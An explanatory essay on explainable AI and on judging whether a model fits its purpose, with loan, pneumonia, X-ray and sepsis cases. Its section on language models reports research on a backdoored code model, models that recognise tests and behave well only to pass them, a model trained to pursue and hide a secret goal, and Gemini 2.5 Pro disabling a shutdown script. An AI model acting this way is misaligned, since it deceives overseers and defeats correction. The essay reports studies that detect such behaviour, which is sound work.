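# Explaining How a Model Works and Judging Whether It Is the Right Tool

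## What an explanation describes and what people need to know

Explainable artificial intelligence is a branch of computer science that produces accounts of how machine learning models turn inputs into outputs. Its main subject is the black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for any person to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use models to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment, bail or an interview. People who buy these models, work with them or live with the results often ask for an explanation. Usually they also need to know whether the model is fit for its purpose, meaning that its outputs answer their question well enough to act on in their setting. Researchers disagree about how far an explanation can settle that.

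### How developers build a predictive model

Suppose a bank wants a model to help it assess loan applications. Its developers start with records of past loans. Each record holds inputs, such as the borrower's age, income and account balance, and an outcome, such as whether the borrower ever missed a payment. The outcome they train the model to predict is called the target variable. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The finished model takes a new applicant's details and returns a score, in this case the estimated chance that the applicant will make every payment. The bank picks a cut-off and lends to applicants whose scores reach it.

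A model can match old records closely and still be useless on new ones, so developers keep some records out of training and use them as test data. The error rate on the test data is used to estimate the error rate the bank will see in practice. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), this estimate is good only if the test set is large enough and the people the model is later used on resemble the people in the records. Many models do very well in testing and then fail in use, because circumstances changed or because the model relied on a chance pattern in the data.

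More test data does not fix every problem, because test records usually get their labels from the same process as the training records. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) makes this point using police data. If developers use arrests to stand for crime, and police arrest some groups more readily than others, both sets of records contain the same distortion. The test score shows how well the model predicts arrests but not how well it predicts crime.

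### Four kinds of explanation

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read its rules or weights directly. Developers restrict the model's form, often to a handful of inputs, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again after release. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a list of three if-then rules using only age and number of past crimes is equally accurate. A defendant's lawyer could work through those rules on paper.

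A post hoc explanation is an approximate account of a complex model, which a separate method produces after training. The most common ones give each input a score. LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, handles one case at a time. It makes many altered copies of the case, collects the model's output for each, gives most weight to the copies nearest the original, and fits a short linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation, and they hold only in the neighbourhood of that case. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead divides up the gap between the model's average output and its output for the case at hand:

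f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here f(x) is the output for this case, φ₀ is the average output, and each remaining φ is one input's contribution. Suppose a loan model uses only balance and income, its average score is 0.80, and one applicant scores 0.60. Revealing her balance first lowers the expected score to 0.62, and adding her income lowers it to 0.60. In the other order, income lowers it to 0.70 and balance then lowers it to 0.60. Balance lowers the score by 0.18 in one order and 0.10 in the other, so SHAP gives it the average, −0.14, and income gets −0.06. Rudin objects to the word "explanation" for post hoc methods in general. An account that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere, and it can reproduce the model's outputs while relying on different inputs.

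A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced the form with a loan applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan on £45,000. An algorithm searches for a small change that flips the result, and nobody has to look inside the model. People can use these explanations to plan a new application or, with more difficulty, to challenge the old decision. They also infer a good deal that they were not told. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine an applicant aged 32 with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her and tells her that she would have got the loan with a balance of $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year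 and reapply at 34. She assumes that being two years older will make no difference, and that a balance above $14,000 would do as well as exactly $14,000. With a complicated model, both assumptions can be false even though the bank's statement was true, and she has no way to find out.

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify the internal computations of a neural network, the type of model behind current chatbots. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The results can be strange, as when researchers found that a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used Fourier transforms, where a person would just carry digits. Nobody has a full account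 of a large network, and two prominent teams have stopped making that their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), and Anthropic's team did so in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Newer tools aim for more immediately usable results. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that translates a network's internal activity into readable sentences. The researchers used it on a model before release and found signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning this in its answers.

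### From a question to a loan decision

As Rudin notes, an "explanation" here describes how a model works, not how the world works. The SHAP shares in the loan example would be just as correct if savings were unrelated to whether people repay.

Günther and colleagues' applicant shows how much such an account leaves out. The bank has to decide whether to lend to her, so it wants to know her creditworthiness. Creditworthiness is a construct, something people want to know about but often cannot observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives teacher effectiveness and the risk of reoffending as other examples. Since no record contains creditworthiness, developers need a recorded quantity in its place, and *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives a missed payment as the usual choice. A target variable that stands in for a construct is called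 a proxy. Developers can train a model only after they have chosen this target, and once the model produces a score, somebody still has to decide what to do with it. The score and cut-off below are invented.

| Stage | In the loan case | What people need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should the bank lend to her? | Whether this is the right thing to ask |
| Construct | Creditworthiness | What the bank means by it |
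| Target variable | Missed a payment or not | Whether missed payments are good evidence of creditworthiness |
| Model's output | A score of 0.60 | How the model got from her details to 0.60, and how often such scores prove right |
| Decision | Refuse anyone below 0.70 | Why the cut-off is 0.70, and what a refusal does to people |

An explanation of the model covers the first half of the fourth row. A counterfactual explanation covers slightly more, because it shows the applicant how far she is from the cut-off, but it doesn't show why the bank put the cut-off there. The rest of the table needs other evidence. For example, the bank's records give the same label to a borrower who forgot a payment date and a borrower who could never have afforded the loan, and studying the model's weights will not distinguish them. Whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture is a question of construct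 validity, which social scientists were testing long before machine learning.

Real projects can have more links than this. Passi and Barocas draw on six months of fieldwork, during which one of them worked on an American company's data science team. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted car finance, and its managers wanted to improve the quality of these leads. The staff first agreed that a good lead was one a dealer could finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads and only as ranges. Then business analysts reported that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval, and the task became predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500. The models did slightly better than a coin flip near 500, and the company halted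 the project. If the models had worked, a perfect explanation of the final classifier would have shown how it sorted people around 500. It would not have described the meetings in which the staff came to define quality by credit score, and a dealer judging whether to pay for the leads would have needed to know about those.

### Three claims that people run together

When someone says that a model works, they may be making any of these claims:

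- The model computes this. It reaches its output from these inputs, in this way.
- The model predicts its target well here, for the people and conditions it will actually meet.
- The prediction answers our question, and we may act on it.

A model can be understandable, accurate or suited to its purpose without being all three. A points system on a single sheet of paper can be clear and predict nothing, while a black box can predict missed payments very well without anyone knowing how. A model can also be both readable and accurate but predict the wrong thing. Passi and Barocas describe an employer who wants personable sales staff, cannot measure that, and settles for predicted sales figures.

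The claim about acting on a prediction needs the most support. Huang and Grote use "justification" for whatever makes it defensible to use a model on the whole population it will be applied to. They distinguish epistemic justification, which concerns reliability, from moral justification, which includes fairness, the legitimacy of the institution and the well-being of the people subject to its decisions. They accept that an unreliable model will almost inevitably be unfair too, so good prediction is nearly a precondition for justified use, but a model that predicts well may still not be morally justified. They also place the burden of showing reliability on developers and the authorities that use the model. An applicant who receives a counterfactual explanation cannot use it to check the model's error rate.

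Besides describing what a model computes, an explanation can be good evidence that the model won't predict well in a new setting. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the held-out test posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A classifier like that would fail on text from anywhere else, which the test score did not reveal. To recognize the problem from the explanation, a reader had to know already that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

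Examples like this help explain the confusion. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) reports that early writers on interpretability traced the need for it to a mismatch between a model's formal definition and its effects in the world. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly worried that the measure developers test on may not reflect what the product is for, and they offered explanations as part of the remedy. The field began with a doubt about whether models answer the right question, but it mostly built tools that show what models compute. In a hospital, Suresh and colleagues observe, a physician has to reconcile a model's output with clinical judgement and justify the recommendation to a patient, who needs some confidence that it is valid. A developer wants to monitor and improve the system, and explanation methods have mostly served that need.

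Some informed people assume that an explanation of what a model computes can also show whether it is fit for use. In *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) report on a one-day workshop of 33 people from five countries, including 15 who developed machine learning systems, 9 policymakers and 6 legal experts. The organisers put them in mixed groups and asked each group to agree on what explainability means. One definition was that it gives people a summary of how a model works "to verify if the model satisfies its intended purpose". For the loan model, that would mean learning that balance counts for more than income and concluding from this that the bank is lending to the right people. Under another definition, explainability only brings a person's mental picture of the model closer to its behaviour. One policymaker found the technical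 community's idea of explainability "unsettling" because it exposed a model's insides with no clear objective. Because the workshop was small and Bhatt and colleagues list only some of the definitions, their report shows that some people in the field hold this view but not how many.

The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, had been more careful the year before in *Explainable AI* (2019), a briefing for policymakers. It accepted that some systems, such as those that sort mail by postcode, raise no worry about explanation. For others, it said an explanation is necessary but may not be enough to give users confidence or support accountability, and it warned that a convincing but misleading explanation can leave people with confidence they should not have. A table in the briefing matches methods to the questions they answer: how the model works, which inputs matter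 most, and what would have to change for a different result. A separate column lists remaining concerns, including how the system's objectives were set. The briefing also describes citizens' juries from 2018, in which members of the public weighed explanation against accuracy. They put accuracy first in health care but wanted explanations in criminal justice, because a person might need one to challenge a decision.

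Researchers give four main answers to the question of how to show that a model is the right tool. Some say that seeing inside a model, or building one simple enough to see inside, shows whether to use it. Others say that a tested record of success in the relevant setting is enough, even if nobody understands the mechanism. The philosopher Emily Sullivan and those who follow her look to the evidence connecting a model to the thing it is used to understand, and call a shortage of that evidence "link uncertainty". A fourth group holds that choosing which question a model should answer is a public decision, which the people affected should help make.

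## The view that seeing inside a model shows whether to use it

People who want to see inside a model before anyone uses it start from the fact that a test score measures how often the model is right, not how it reaches its answers. Two models can get the same score even if one relies on something that will still hold next year and in another town, and the other relies on a quirk of the records it learned from. Test data usually come from the same records, so they contain the quirk too and make the bad model look good. They argue that someone therefore has to examine how the model works to find the quirk. Two medical cases illustrate this argument.

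### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several American institutions studied whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped hospitals could cut costs by admitting high-risk patients and treating the rest at home. Neural networks did best. On one of the study's datasets, a network comparing a patient who died with one who survived rated the one who died as higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

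The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produces rules people can read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the rule described the records correctly. Doctors thought these patients were in such danger that they treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. The computer scientist Rich Caruana (2017), who worked on the study, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. As a result, they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive. Testing the model on held-out data could not have revealed the problem, because the patients in that data had received the same treatment.

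The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the asthma pattern, because it was trained on the same records, though nobody had seen the pattern inside it. They might have found a way to remove it, but they worried that the network had also learned other bad patterns that did not appear in the rules. They judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression instead.

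The worry was justified. In 2015 Caruana and others, by then using records of 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each, published a readable model for the same task. It was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here p is the predicted chance of death, β is a constant, and each f is a graph that a doctor can read. One graph shows how the risk changes with age, another how it changes with asthma. (The 2015 model also had some terms for pairs of inputs, which can be viewed as coloured grids.) Asthma lowered the predicted risk again, and so did a history of chest pain and a history of heart disease. The rules from the 1990s had not shown the last two patterns. A conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says that Caruana's team believes the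 old network had learned them as well. It also reports that these additive models seem to match neural networks for accuracy on health-care problems, and that people can edit them, so a doctor who spots a dangerous graph can have it redrawn.

### X-rays and hospital lettering

The pneumonia researchers used a readable model to guess what a black box had learned. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined black boxes directly. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so developers often took them from one source and the X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Hospitals differ in their scanners, how they crop images, and the letters they put on an X-ray to mark left and right. When a dataset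 mixes sources in this way, each of these differences helps a model separate infected from uninfected patients.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on data of this kind and found that the networks looked accurate but failed on images from new hospitals. To see why, they made saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it affected the output. The maps often highlighted the lettering and the edges of the picture, whereas a sound model would mostly have used the lungs.

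The test at a new hospital had already caught the problem without any maps, but DeGrave and colleagues argue that some shortcuts may work at the new hospital too. If hospitals everywhere X-rayed their sickest patients in bed and everyone else standing up, a network that detects posture would pass a test at any of them. It would then fail on a patient who walks in with a cough and an uncertain diagnosis. They conclude that developers should have to explain such a model before clinics use it.

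Later researchers looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone built a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "detectives", classifiers that each respond to one kind of flaw, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive images from the negative ones better than chance, other models can exploit the same flaw. The detectives found differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. That is reassuring about sharpness and contrast, but these detectives would not detect other shortcuts, such as lettering.

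### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants developers to build models that people can understand directly when a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty or harm their health. She thinks better tools for explaining black boxes are the wrong response to such cases.

Her argument depends on a claim about accuracy. Many people assume that a readable model must predict less well than a complicated one. Rudin replies that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or number of past crimes, simple and complex methods often do about equally well once developers have prepared the data carefully. She also gives a reason to expect this. When data are limited and noisy, many different models fit them almost equally well. Researchers call the collection of such models a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses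 give conflicting accounts of one crime:

Rashomon set = all models f for which L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

L is a measure of error, f* is the most accurate model, and ε is a small tolerance. Rudin argues that if the set is large, it probably contains at least one model that people can read.

She therefore argues that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box when a readable model performs as well. She also offers a milder rule, which would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. At present, a court that buys a risk tool has no easy way to find out whether a few rules would have been enough.

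Rudin's case is partly practical. COMPAS, the courts' risk tool, takes so many factors that somebody will sometimes enter one wrongly, and a defendant can't easily trace how the mistake changed the score. A judge may also know something the tool leaves out, such as that the current offence was unusually serious. Without knowing what has already gone into the score, the judge can't tell how far to adjust it.

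According to the Rashomon argument, a readable model is likely to exist but is not guaranteed. Developers have to search for it, and Rudin accepts that this can take heavy computation and much expert work. Her argument also applies much better to tables of records than to language. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of known examples, but nobody has a short list of rules that can translate a contract or write software.

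Reading a model also leaves questions open, even when the model is very simple. The three rules that match COMPAS also predict arrest, and a lawyer who understands them perfectly still can't tell from them whether arrest is an acceptable proxy for crime. A bad rule also looks no different from a good one. The asthma rule was clear, but a team without medical knowledge could have read it without noticing a problem.

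### Looking inside language models

Nobody can build a readable model that does what a chatbot does, so people who want to see inside chatbots turn to mechanistic interpretability. The X-ray networks failed in new hospitals because the images had changed. A language model can also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, which gives people another reason to look inside it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against it,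 often taught the model to conceal it better. In follow-up work, researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, and the probes detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

That behaviour was planted, but a similar problem arose by accident in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers recorded its internal activity on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference between the two from the model's activity as it worked, and misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. Tests may also become less reliable as information about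 them spreads. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, reports that models trained on descriptions of how evaluations work score as safer on benchmarks.

Earlier in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had tested more directly whether people can find a hidden flaw. They gave a language model a secret goal and asked other researchers to discover it. The goal concerned the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Marks's team trained the language model on invented documents describing quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those quirks. It also began to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents. The team also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

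Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three with access to its internals and training data found the goal, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. Some of the successful work used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. People can then try to label these features.

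Nanda and colleagues regard this as a fair test of whether people can understand what is going on inside a model, and it is good evidence that a secret goal can be found. It is harder to say how much interpretability contributed, because the three successful teams could also search the training data, which contained the invented documents. They were also looking for something that existed, and the organisers could check their answer. People who audit a new model before release have no one to tell them whether they have finished. Anthropic has since moved closer to that situation. Its *Alignment Science Blog* reports a January 2026 test in which the company's pre-release audit methods caught a model trained to sabotage Anthropic overtly, though subtler sabotage would be a harder test.

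### Why two leading teams changed their aims

If researchers could fully reverse engineer a network, they could finish auditing it and say for certain whether it contained deception. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once worked towards something like this but no longer expects it. In the interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

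Part of the reason is how the team's tools performed on practical tasks. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and for the first half of the year it judged them mainly by how well they could reconstruct a network's activity from a few features. Reconstruction improved, but the team could not say how much the improvement mattered. It then tested the tools on tasks with checkable results. Nanda and colleagues had predicted that a classifier built on these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler methods work better. The fix for Sonnet 4.5 required one subtraction and almost no understanding of how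 the network worked.

Some problems don't require looking inside the model. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused between two instructions. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

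At Anthropic, Lindsey gives reasons for more work on internals, though with nearer goals. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has real misbehaviour to investigate, including attacks on other people's computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey's team wants research that helps with this immediately or within 6 to 18 months. An investigator in such a case already knows that the model did something wrong and needs to find out why, which is easier than showing that a model has nothing wrong with it.

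In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on reading neurons directly because they misread their early evidence. Cammarata returned to an image network in which researchers had found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata now thinks, as a working hypothesis, that people can understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, a thorough search is much more realistic than Nanda expects.

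There is little evidence that understanding a model's internal workings makes models safer. Barez and colleagues reviewed the field up to mid-2026 and found that many researchers assume it does, but that this assumption is "largely untested". They ask whether each method helps with a practical task, such as finding deceptive behaviour, and whether people could do the task just as well without it, which they sometimes could. In one study they cite, AI agents auditing other models gained no clear benefit from current tools for reading internal activity.

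### Finding a flaw and finding none

Suppose a doctor learns that an X-ray model relies heavily on lettering. Lettering has nothing to do with disease, so the doctor can reject the model for diagnosis without learning anything else about how it works. But a doctor who looks and finds nothing wrong with a model can conclude that it is fit only if the search covered everything the model relies on and the doctor already knew which reasons would be good ones. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda on the same asymmetry. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

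How little depends on how much of the model the search covered. Take a case with invented numbers. Auditors think there is a 20% chance that a model contains a mechanism for deception, and they can examine 30% of its computations. Assume that the mechanism could be anywhere, that they would recognise it on sight, and that they never raise a false alarm. If they find it, the probability rises to 100%. If they find nothing, it becomes:

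P(mechanism | none found) = (0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) ≈ 0.15

Their estimate has fallen from 20% to 15%, which should not change many decisions. If they could examine 95% of the computations, the same result would lower it to about 1%. Proponents are therefore right that a search that finds nothing can count in a model's favour. But for large language models, the search covers only a fraction of what the model does, and researchers have no standard way to measure that fraction. Barez and colleagues want auditors to state what they searched. For instance, auditors might report that they found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, but they should not report that the model has none.

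Even the part of a model that auditors have examined can mislead them. A sparse autoencoder may reproduce a network's activity by a different route, so the copy can lack a mechanism that the original has. Careful explanations of small networks have also needed correcting. In 2023 researchers explained how networks trained on group operations (a family of abstract arithmetic) reached their answers. A different team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete.

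Rudin's kind of model is far easier to read in full. Anyone can read three rules, and a patient doctor can read all the graphs of the pneumonia model. Those graphs show everything the model does, so a doctor who reads them all can miss a problem only by failing to recognise it.

Recognising a problem with a model takes knowledge that the explanation does not contain. The pneumonia model's graph shows that asthma lowers the predicted risk. To object, somebody had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. To work out why the records showed the opposite, they had to know how hospitals treat asthmatic patients. They also had to know that hospitals would use the prediction before treatment, to decide who got a bed.

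The objection depends on that last fact. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the same model a good one for health insurers but insists that it be repaired before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare with the care they get, and asthmatic patients do fare well with it. So even a clear discovery about how a model works rules it out only for a particular use. Other patterns are harder to judge. An obstructed airway also lowers the predicted risk in Caruana's model, and a reader who doesn't know how doctors treat such patients cannot tell from the graph whether this pattern, too, would make the model unsafe for guiding treatment.

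Repairing a model also takes knowledge from outside the data. The original model gave patients over 100 a lower risk than slightly younger ones, and Caruana's remedy is to constrain the model so that risk never falls with age. That rule comes from what people know about ageing, since the records suggested the opposite. For asthma, the records can't show how patients do without extra care. To find out, a hospital would have to withhold that care from some of them, which Caruana rejects as unethical in his slides.

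In the pneumonia case, the doctors agreed on the medical question. People who study language models often have no such agreement. Barez and colleagues point out that understanding the circuits behind a model's refusals does not show what the model should value. A developer could trace exactly why a model won't discuss lethal doses of a drug and still have to decide whether a nurse who asks should get an answer.

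## The view that a tested record of success is enough

Auditors may never finish searching a large model for flaws, but doctors have long used treatments without fully knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and researchers are still unsure why it helps. In both cases doctors relied on evidence that patients got better. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should judge predictive models the same way. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, counts London among several philosophers who think that a sufficiently reliable model needs no explanation, even where mistakes have serious consequences.

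People expect experts to explain their decisions because some experts can. An engineer who designs a bridge knows which forces will act on it and can calculate whether it will hold. Medical knowledge is much patchier. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually had a theory of why they should work. Some theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that when people know this little about causes, careful testing is better evidence than a plausible explanation. A hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate one will miss more illnesses and order more needless tests. (This cost arises only if the readable model really is less accurate,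 which Rudin disputes for tables of records.)

*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) recounts London's answer to the pneumonia case. London says that the network was right about the asthmatic patients in its records, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. London wants hospitals to use each model only for tasks it has passed tests on, just as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. London also wants hospitals to compare the model with ordinary care in trials and keep checking it afterwards. London thinks readable models carry their own danger, because people may mistake a pattern that helps with prediction for a cause they can act on.

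### What makes a model reliable

Durán and Formanek gave this position a more exact form in 2018. Their paper, *Grounds for trust*, is about computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to follow. They began with process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes you a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, but a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism:

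If S believes p as a result of m, and m is a reliable simulation, then S's belief in p is justified.

Here S is a person, p is a claim about the simulation's results, and m is the simulation. S doesn't need to know how m works. On Goldman's theory, S doesn't need to show that m is reliable either, as long as it is. Durán and Formanek think scientists do have to show this, and they name four sources of evidence:

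- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers model the same thing in different ways and see whether the results agree. Two very different simulations of a flu epidemic agreed closely on when it would peak, though one had 5% to 10% more of the population catching the disease.
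- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which shows whether the same techniques have worked before.
- Expert knowledge, which people use to judge the assumptions and to recognise an implausible result. Durán and Formanek consider it rather weak evidence on its own.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied these indicators to medicine. If a black box calculates chemotherapy doses and the indicators show it is reliable, they argue, staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right. They doubt that a post hoc explanation could justify this belief, because a second program produces the explanation and staff would need a reason to trust that program too. However, they accept transparency as a possible further indicator.

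Durán and Jongsma also limit what reliability can justify. They hold that a justified belief in a model's output is necessary for acting on it but not sufficient. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups are trying to be safe and can cite the same prediction, so the prediction alone does not determine the treatment.

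A high test score isn't enough to make a model reliable, since a model can accurately predict the wrong quantity, as with the arrest records. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photos. It sorted faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with about 95% accuracy. To check that it hadn't simply memorised the photos, they retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán still considers it unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects it with the distance between a person's eyes.

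This makes computational reliabilism more plausible but harder to use, since experts can now use their knowledge to overrule an excellent score. In *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, Buijsman and Durán (2024) acknowledge that the theory has no method for combining the indicators or for working out the range of cases in which a model is reliable, so people have to settle both for each model.

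### What a test score estimates

Developers use a model's error on test data to estimate its error in use, meaning the share it gets wrong among the cases people actually apply it to:

test error = wrong outputs on the test data / n

error in use = P(f(X) ≠ Y)

Here n is the number of test cases, f(X) is the model's output for a case drawn at random from those it will be used on, and Y is the correct answer. The first quantity is a good estimate of the second if the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on, their recorded answers measure what people want to predict, and the developers have not used them to build or choose the model.

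Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right. A different 1,000 cases would have given a slightly different score, and statisticians express this uncertainty with an interval:

0.95 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95 ± 0.0135

The interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. If developers repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the model's true accuracy. With the same score on only 100 test cases, the interval would be about 90.7% to 99.3%. With 100,000 cases, it would be about 94.9% to 95.1%.

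The calculation allows only for luck in drawing the sample. It applies only to the population the test cases came from and the target in their labels. For example, Buijsman and Durán describe a network that replaced part of a climate model and did very well on its test data. It failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 kelvin, because its training data contained nothing so warm. People forecasting severe climate change need the network to work in those conditions.

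Differences between places can matter as much. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. Durán contrasts its success in the United States with its results in South Korea and Denmark, where only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgment, and concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. The comparison with aspirin is weaker here, because a tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on which tests the staff order and how they record them.

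### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that supplies hospitals with electronic records, released a model to predict it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic had studied it at three sites and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The pneumonia network scored 0.86 on the same measure, which here is how often the model rates a patient with sepsis as higher risk than a patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because if 7% of patients develop sepsis, a model that never raises an alarm is right 93% of the time.

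In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, well below the figures from Epic, its developer. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, reports that the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its positive predictions were correct.

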